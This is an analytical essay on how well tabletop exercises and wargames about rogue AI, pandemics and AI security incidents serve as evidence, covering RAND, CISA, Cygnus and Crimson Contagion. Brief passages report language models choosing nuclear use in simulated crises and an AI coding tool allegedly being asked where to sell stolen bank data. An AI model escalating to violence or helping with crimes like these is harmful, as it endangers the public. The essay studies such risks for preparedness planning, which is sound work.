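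Players may also have problems that they don't mention during play. The US health department's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a four-day exercise about an influenza pandemic. During play, three of the 12 participating states said they were unclear about how the federal government would distribute vaccines and stockpiled supplies. At a meeting afterwards, nearly all 12 confirmed that they had the same problem. Some may have agreed because a colleague had just complained. Still, an organiser who counted only what people said during play would have concluded that just 25% of the states had the problem. RAND could guard against this by giving players a list of possible problems after each session and asking them privately which ones they had noticed.

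### Who plays and who leads

People who think the danger from AI is exaggerated would probably decline RAND's invitation, so a group's agreement that the country should prepare for rogue AI partly reflects who accepted. Most participants in Robot Insurgency were analysts, some of whom worked for RAND and may have known what kind of finding their colleagues hoped for.

The players had nothing to lose, whereas a real minister who delays a model may face a lawsuit, an angry prime minister and a company that moves its offices abroad. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, warn that games also give players a strong bias towards action that they wouldn't have in reality. People who have given up an afternoon to play want to do something, and in the power-grid case, allowing the release as planned would make the session dull.

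An organiser could measure this bias by using control groups. Half the groups would receive the government testers' worrying note, and the other half would receive a note in which the same testers reported finding nothing wrong. If 80% of the first half and 50% of the second delayed the release, the evidence of danger would account for only 30 of the 80 percentage points. Without the control groups, the organiser might report that four in five cabinets would act on such a note.

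The facilitator can also influence a group's decisions. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024), a review of tabletop exercises in computing, includes a study that divides facilitators' mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. A facilitator who asks "Has anyone called the company?" prevents anyone from learning whether the group would have thought of it. If the facilitator doesn't correct a player's mistaken account of the law, the error may spoil the next hour of play. RAND's facilitator also plays the National Security Advisor, so players may take a hint as an instruction.

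### Scripts that contain their lesson

The Robot Insurgency players wanted faster tracing and more selective shutdowns. They may have been right, but the organisers' script had prompted them to consider both attribution and a possible shutdown of digital systems.

The one group that doubted the telephones is more interesting because its players apparently worked the problem out for themselves. Four runs are too few to estimate what share of officials would notice it, since one in four gives a 95% interval of 1% to 81%. But the players still discovered something about the scenario, and the discovery would be just as useful if only one player in a hundred had made it. After-action reports would be easier to judge if the organisers marked each finding as prompted or unprompted.

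RAND staff also write the scenario, choose the players, take the notes and decide which issues mattered most. An easy safeguard would be to have two people sort the notes separately and to publish how often they agree. Two members of Vykopal and colleagues' team did this when screening 140 papers for their review, and their agreement was 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Smith and colleagues give no comparable figure.

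RAND began the Robot Insurgency research on its own initiative and paid for it with operating income and gifts from donors including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations, and nothing in the published work suggests otherwise. But several of these donors also fund other work on catastrophic risks from AI, and funding can affect which scenarios get written even if it doesn't affect the results. The sessions can therefore provide evidence about how people respond to a rogue AI, but not about how likely one is.

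### Research on wargames as evidence

RAND's critics could make most of these complaints about wargames in general. League and Dawson reviewed games whose designers call them "analytic", meaning that the designers control the variables, run the game many times and test a specific hypothesis. In most of these games, the designers had not adequately measured statistical significance, allowed for bias or run enough control games. League and Dawson sympathise, because human players are expensive, come from different backgrounds, and vary in mood and tiredness from day to day. Testing all these variables would take more games than even a well-funded team could run.

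League and Dawson propose using AI players for some of this work, and their small trial shows both the appeal and the difficulty of doing so. They had language models lead two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-running border dispute. In the first version, the models set their own aims, and the countries made some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models still avoided war. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

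An earlier study by Kenneth Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. Other researchers have blamed such results on the models' training texts, which contain much about deterrence and coercion. League and Dawson instead suspect the objectives that game designers set. However, they ran each version of their game only a few times, and it differed from Payne's in at least two ways. It had no fixed goals at first, and players could do anything instead of choosing from a menu. They admit they don't know which difference mattered.

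The results of exercises about frontier models can also depend on how the players are briefed. An organiser could tell one cabinet to protect the public, and another to do so without damaging the country's AI industry. If the second cabinet let FlowGPT keep running, the organiser might conclude that ministers are reluctant to act against a national champion, when the players had simply followed their briefing.

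### Language models as players

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) presents Snow Globe, a system in which language models can play every part, including the facilitator. To test whether players' personalities affect the result, Hogan and Brennen wrote a crisis between two fictional countries that want the same province. A "dove" leader wanted to avoid war at all costs, while a "hawk" put national aims first, even if that meant starting a war. They ran each combination of leaders 20 times.

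| Leaders | Runs that ended in armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Two doves | 1 of 20 |
| One dove, one hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Two hawks | 14 of 20 |

The rise from four conflicts to 14 is too large to put down to luck (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.004), but the rise from one to four could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.34). So even 20 runs, twice as many as RAND held of Viral Uplift, can fail to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 20%. Hogan and Brennen caution against trusting the raw probabilities.

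One tabletop exercise about an AI incident used a single model in place of the whole group of players. It finished in under a minute, whereas a small group of people might take twenty minutes or more. In another exercise, where players had different professions, the "lawyer" was more likely than the "data scientist" to mention legal compliance. After a game, an organiser can ask the system whether anyone consulted a lawyer, which would be useful to count across hundreds of runs.

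Hogan and Brennen used small models that could run on a gaming laptop. Today's models would play ministers much more convincingly, but that would not be evidence of what a real minister would do. A newer problem is that current models' training data may include RAND's published reports. If a simulated minister calls for rapid attribution, the answer could come from reasoning about the scenario or from the reports' accounts of what earlier players wanted.

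For now, AI players are probably most useful for testing a script before officials play it. In the power-grid case, an organiser could run turn 1 two hundred times with different personas. If every version of the minister immediately spots the weak assumption in the safety case, the organiser should hide it better. If players ask for the same missing capability whatever their profession and instructions, the organiser should suspect that the script is causing the request.

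### What players learn

Governments also hold exercises to train people, and training can succeed even if the findings are unreliable. Few researchers have measured whether it does. From their 140 papers, Vykopal and colleagues selected 14 on exercises in computing and industrial control systems. Only three dealt with assessing the participants. Six evaluated the exercise itself, but none of those reported using a specific research method. In two of the six, the evaluation consisted of the trainees' reflections and a discussion with the organisers. Such reflections may overstate the learning, because people who enjoyed a day with colleagues tend to say they learned a lot.

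Vykopal and colleagues summarise earlier reviews of tabletop exercises in health care, which are somewhat more encouraging. One found that tabletops were the easiest disaster exercises to organise and evaluate, and that hospitals could use them to improve their emergency protocols. Another found reports that nursing students gained knowledge. Neither result shows that people perform better in a real emergency months later.

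One of the 14 papers offers a method that organisers of AI exercises could borrow. The organisers define good performance before the exercise. Observers then rate how the players observe the situation, make sense of it, decide and act, scoring each separately for timeliness, accuracy, relevance, completeness and cost-effectiveness. For example, a cabinet that agreed on a delay within half an hour might score well on deciding but badly on acting if nobody wrote an order that the company could follow. An organiser who scored the same people a year later could see whether they had improved.

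Another paper argues that in most exercises, designers choose and simplify the problem in advance, so players never practise working out what the problem is. It proposes that participants bring unsolved problems from their own work. For an AI exercise, a department's lawyer could bring an unresolved legal question, such as whether an old telecommunications law covers a model that customers use over the internet.

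### From a four-hour exercise to a playbook

Unlike most exercises, CISA's first AI exercise led to a published document. On 13 June 2024, more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, working through a simulated security incident involving an AI system. CISA described it as the federal government's first tabletop with the private sector on AI security incidents. Clayton Romans, who helped lead the partnership that ran it, told Axios that the scenario covered current threats and how government and companies could share information about them.

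Romans told CyberScoop that the organisers also wanted to agree on a vocabulary with companies that were new to this kind of work. He said the exercise would help inform a playbook due at the end of 2024. CISA tested a draft in its second exercise and published the playbook in January 2025, a few weeks late. The playbook describes what companies can voluntarily report about an AI security incident and what CISA does with the information.

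CISA had a playbook to write, used two exercises to improve it and finished it in about seven months. It is harder to tell how much the players contributed. CISA did not disclose the incident it simulated in June, so outsiders could not check whether the playbook fixed any problems the exercise exposed. The playbook also does not address the hardest decisions, because it is about sharing information, which gives nobody the power to delay or withdraw a model.

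People can also fall back on habit instead of following a playbook. In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive warned the government about Fable 5 through phone calls, rather than through the orderly exchange between technical teams that CISA had spent two exercises preparing. The calls may well have been the fastest way to get attention.

### Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

Pandemic planners held large exercises shortly before a real pandemic, so it is possible to compare what they found with what happened next.

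Exercise Cygnus, held in 2016, was a three-day British rehearsal for a severe influenza pandemic. Its final report concluded that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient" for the extreme demands of such an event, according to Peters, in *Lloyd*. Mark Lloyd, chief executive of the Local Government Association, told the public inquiry into Covid-19 that central government had kept the lessons secret from local government. This made it hard for councils to correct the weaknesses.

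After Cygnus, the UK government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in 2017, which the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health chaired together. Officials also drafted a pandemic influenza bill, and ministers drew on it for the emergency Coronavirus Act in 2020. But other work stalled, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024). In February 2018 the board recognised that planners needed a clearer definition of "vulnerable individuals" in a pandemic. The inquiry found that the government did not act on this sufficiently, and when Covid-19 arrived, most plans did not define vulnerable groups. The only UK-wide pandemic strategy still dated from 2011, five years before Cygnus.

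That strategy dealt with influenza, although it was meant to be adaptable to other diseases. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that the government has been criticised for letting an influenza plan shape its early response to Covid-19, and that Sally Davies, a former chief medical officer, has said she regretted relying on it. Cygnus was also about influenza, so a government that had corrected every fault it revealed might still have been preparing for the wrong disease. Similarly, a cabinet that fixed every problem raised in the FlowGPT sessions would be better defended against cyberattacks but might still not know how to respond to an engineered virus.

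Crimson Contagion was much larger. It began with two tabletops and a seminar and ended with a functional exercise. In a functional exercise, officials do their own jobs, often from their own operations centres, while organisers simulate the emergency. This one ran from 13 to 16 August 2019, with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals responding to a simulated outbreak of a new influenza virus from China. The scenario included a forecast of 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

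Several findings were about who had the authority to make decisions. Federal plans made HHS the lead agency, but HHS had no way to assign tasks to other departments. Participants were unsure how the government could use the Defense Production Act to make companies produce supplies. HHS and the emergency management agency FEMA both sent the White House briefings for senior leaders, causing confusion about whose were official. HHS also found that the country could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as a dangerous new strain appeared.

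A lawyer could have found the first of these gaps without an exercise, and the report goes through one presidential directive and five statutes to explain it. The duplicate briefings, by contrast, emerged in the exercise because two agencies were each doing what they thought was their job, at the same time and for the same reader. An exercise with a single committee, like RAND's, could not have revealed this problem. An AI exercise in which CAISI, the NSA and the Commerce Department worked in separate rooms might well produce three different briefings on the same model.

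HuffPost, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that the Trump administration did little about many of the exercise's lessons. The criticism is only partly fair, because there was so little time. Robert Kadlec, the official in charge of the exercise, signed his covering letter on 9 December 2019, and the report is dated January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first case of Covid-19. Nobody could have built a domestic mask industry by then. But officials had known since August that they needed to decide which agency briefs the White House, and that decision should not take long.

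The department also restricted the report to people who needed to know and told them to keep it in a locked container. It released the full text in September 2020, after a freedom of information request, when the shortages were already obvious to the public.

In both countries, the exercises identified serious weaknesses that the pandemic later exposed. This is the best evidence that preparedness exercises can find real problems, but it comes from two cases that people remember because a pandemic followed. Organisers have held many other exercises about disasters that never came, and nobody knows how many of their findings were wrong. Exercises about rogue AI agents also have much less to draw on than Crimson Contagion, which had practising officials, known laws and a familiar kind of disease.

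### What the AI companies rehearse

Curi reported in October 2026 that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had been privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe. They think the most likely trigger is a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told her they expected a major event within six to twelve months. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's teams discuss a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

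The planners focus mainly on the public and political revolt that would follow a disaster. They assume that Democrats in Congress would quickly try to shut down AI, but that this would be difficult because the economy depends on building data centres and people have already downloaded open-weight models. Much of the planning is about educating members of Congress. The companies see no chance of new regulation passing now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster.

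Companies have good reason to prepare, and some of what they tell Congress may be correct. But in a real crisis they would have rehearsed their arguments, while officials might be hearing them for the first time. The players in Two Moonshots experienced some of this when a company asked them for help. An organiser could go further by giving the person playing the company draft legislation and a week to prepare, while the ministers get the usual briefing.

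Blame might also be hard to assign. Curi describes an attack on South Korean financial organisations in which a hacker allegedly used Chinese AI tools, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it. A minister who wanted to suspend the model responsible would have at least two to consider, and each developer could truthfully say that the hacker had also used another company's model.

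It isn't clear from Curi's reporting whether the companies also practise the technical side, such as how quickly they could cut off a dangerous customer or roll back a model, and who would tell the government. OpenAI's description is broad enough to include this. Governments could ask, since a company that has timed its own shutdown can tell a minister how long it would take.

### False confidence

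An exercise can leave officials overconfident, because they may think they have rehearsed an action that they only discussed. For example, players in a two-hour discussion say they would suspend access to a model, and the scenario moves on without anyone checking whether the order would be lawful or would reach someone who could carry it out.

Cygnus and Crimson Contagion should have carried less risk of false reassurance, because their organisers reported plainly that the UK and the US were not ready. The risk is greater when an exercise reports that something worked. For instance, HHS recorded that senior officials had the systems they needed to meet online during a pandemic. That was useful to know, but the finding came from four days in August when everyone knew the meetings were coming.

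Supporters of exercises can reply that a government doesn't have to rely on impressions, because it can track each finding and test the plan again after fixing it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* include a procedure for tracking findings. Each government in the UK should publish its findings within three months of a civil emergency exercise, then follow with a plan of specific steps. Civil Service World reports a six-month deadline for that plan and says the inquiry also wants a single online archive of all exercise reports. If Britain had followed this rule in 2016, councils could have read the Cygnus findings the next year.

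The UK Government (2025) published updates in June on its progress with two recommendations, to hold regular pandemic exercises and to publish their lessons. Both were still open, though it had closed a related recommendation about preparedness reports. In its response to the inquiry's second report, it promised to record progress on a dashboard.

The inquiry allows governments to withhold an exercise report for national security reasons. That exception could easily cover most exercises about frontier models, which tend to involve hacking, intelligence or weapons. A government could still publish the number of findings, the department responsible for each and the expected completion date without describing the simulated attack. Security-cleared members of a parliamentary committee could read the rest.

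Tracking works only if the findings are specific enough to check. A finding such as "improve coordination with developers" can stay on a dashboard for years, or be removed after one meeting. It would be easier to check whether the duty minister's office can reach the company's duty officer within 30 minutes at night, because someone could test that with a phone call. Many of the capabilities that RAND lists, such as rapid analysis of an AI model, would need rewriting in this way before a government could say that it had them.

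A high completion rate can also mislead. Suppose that suspending a model safely requires a legal power, a trusted test result, a contact at the company, a way to cut off access and a plan for customers who depend on the model. If each has an 80% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all five work is only 33%, so the minister would probably fail to suspend the model safely despite a reassuring 80% on the dashboard.

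Replaying the plan is a better check, because the five parts have to work together. But if the same people play the same scenario twice, they will do better the second time because they remember it. A fair replay needs new players, an altered scenario and preferably no warning. It also needs to be repeated, because a few runs are weak evidence, as with the four runs of Robot Insurgency. Even three successes in a row would support only a success rate above about 37%.

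Few governments will hold enough replays to get a precise figure, and they may not need one. A single failed replay is informative even when a single success isn't. If a replay shows that the duty officer's phone number no longer works, the government can correct it without holding more replays.
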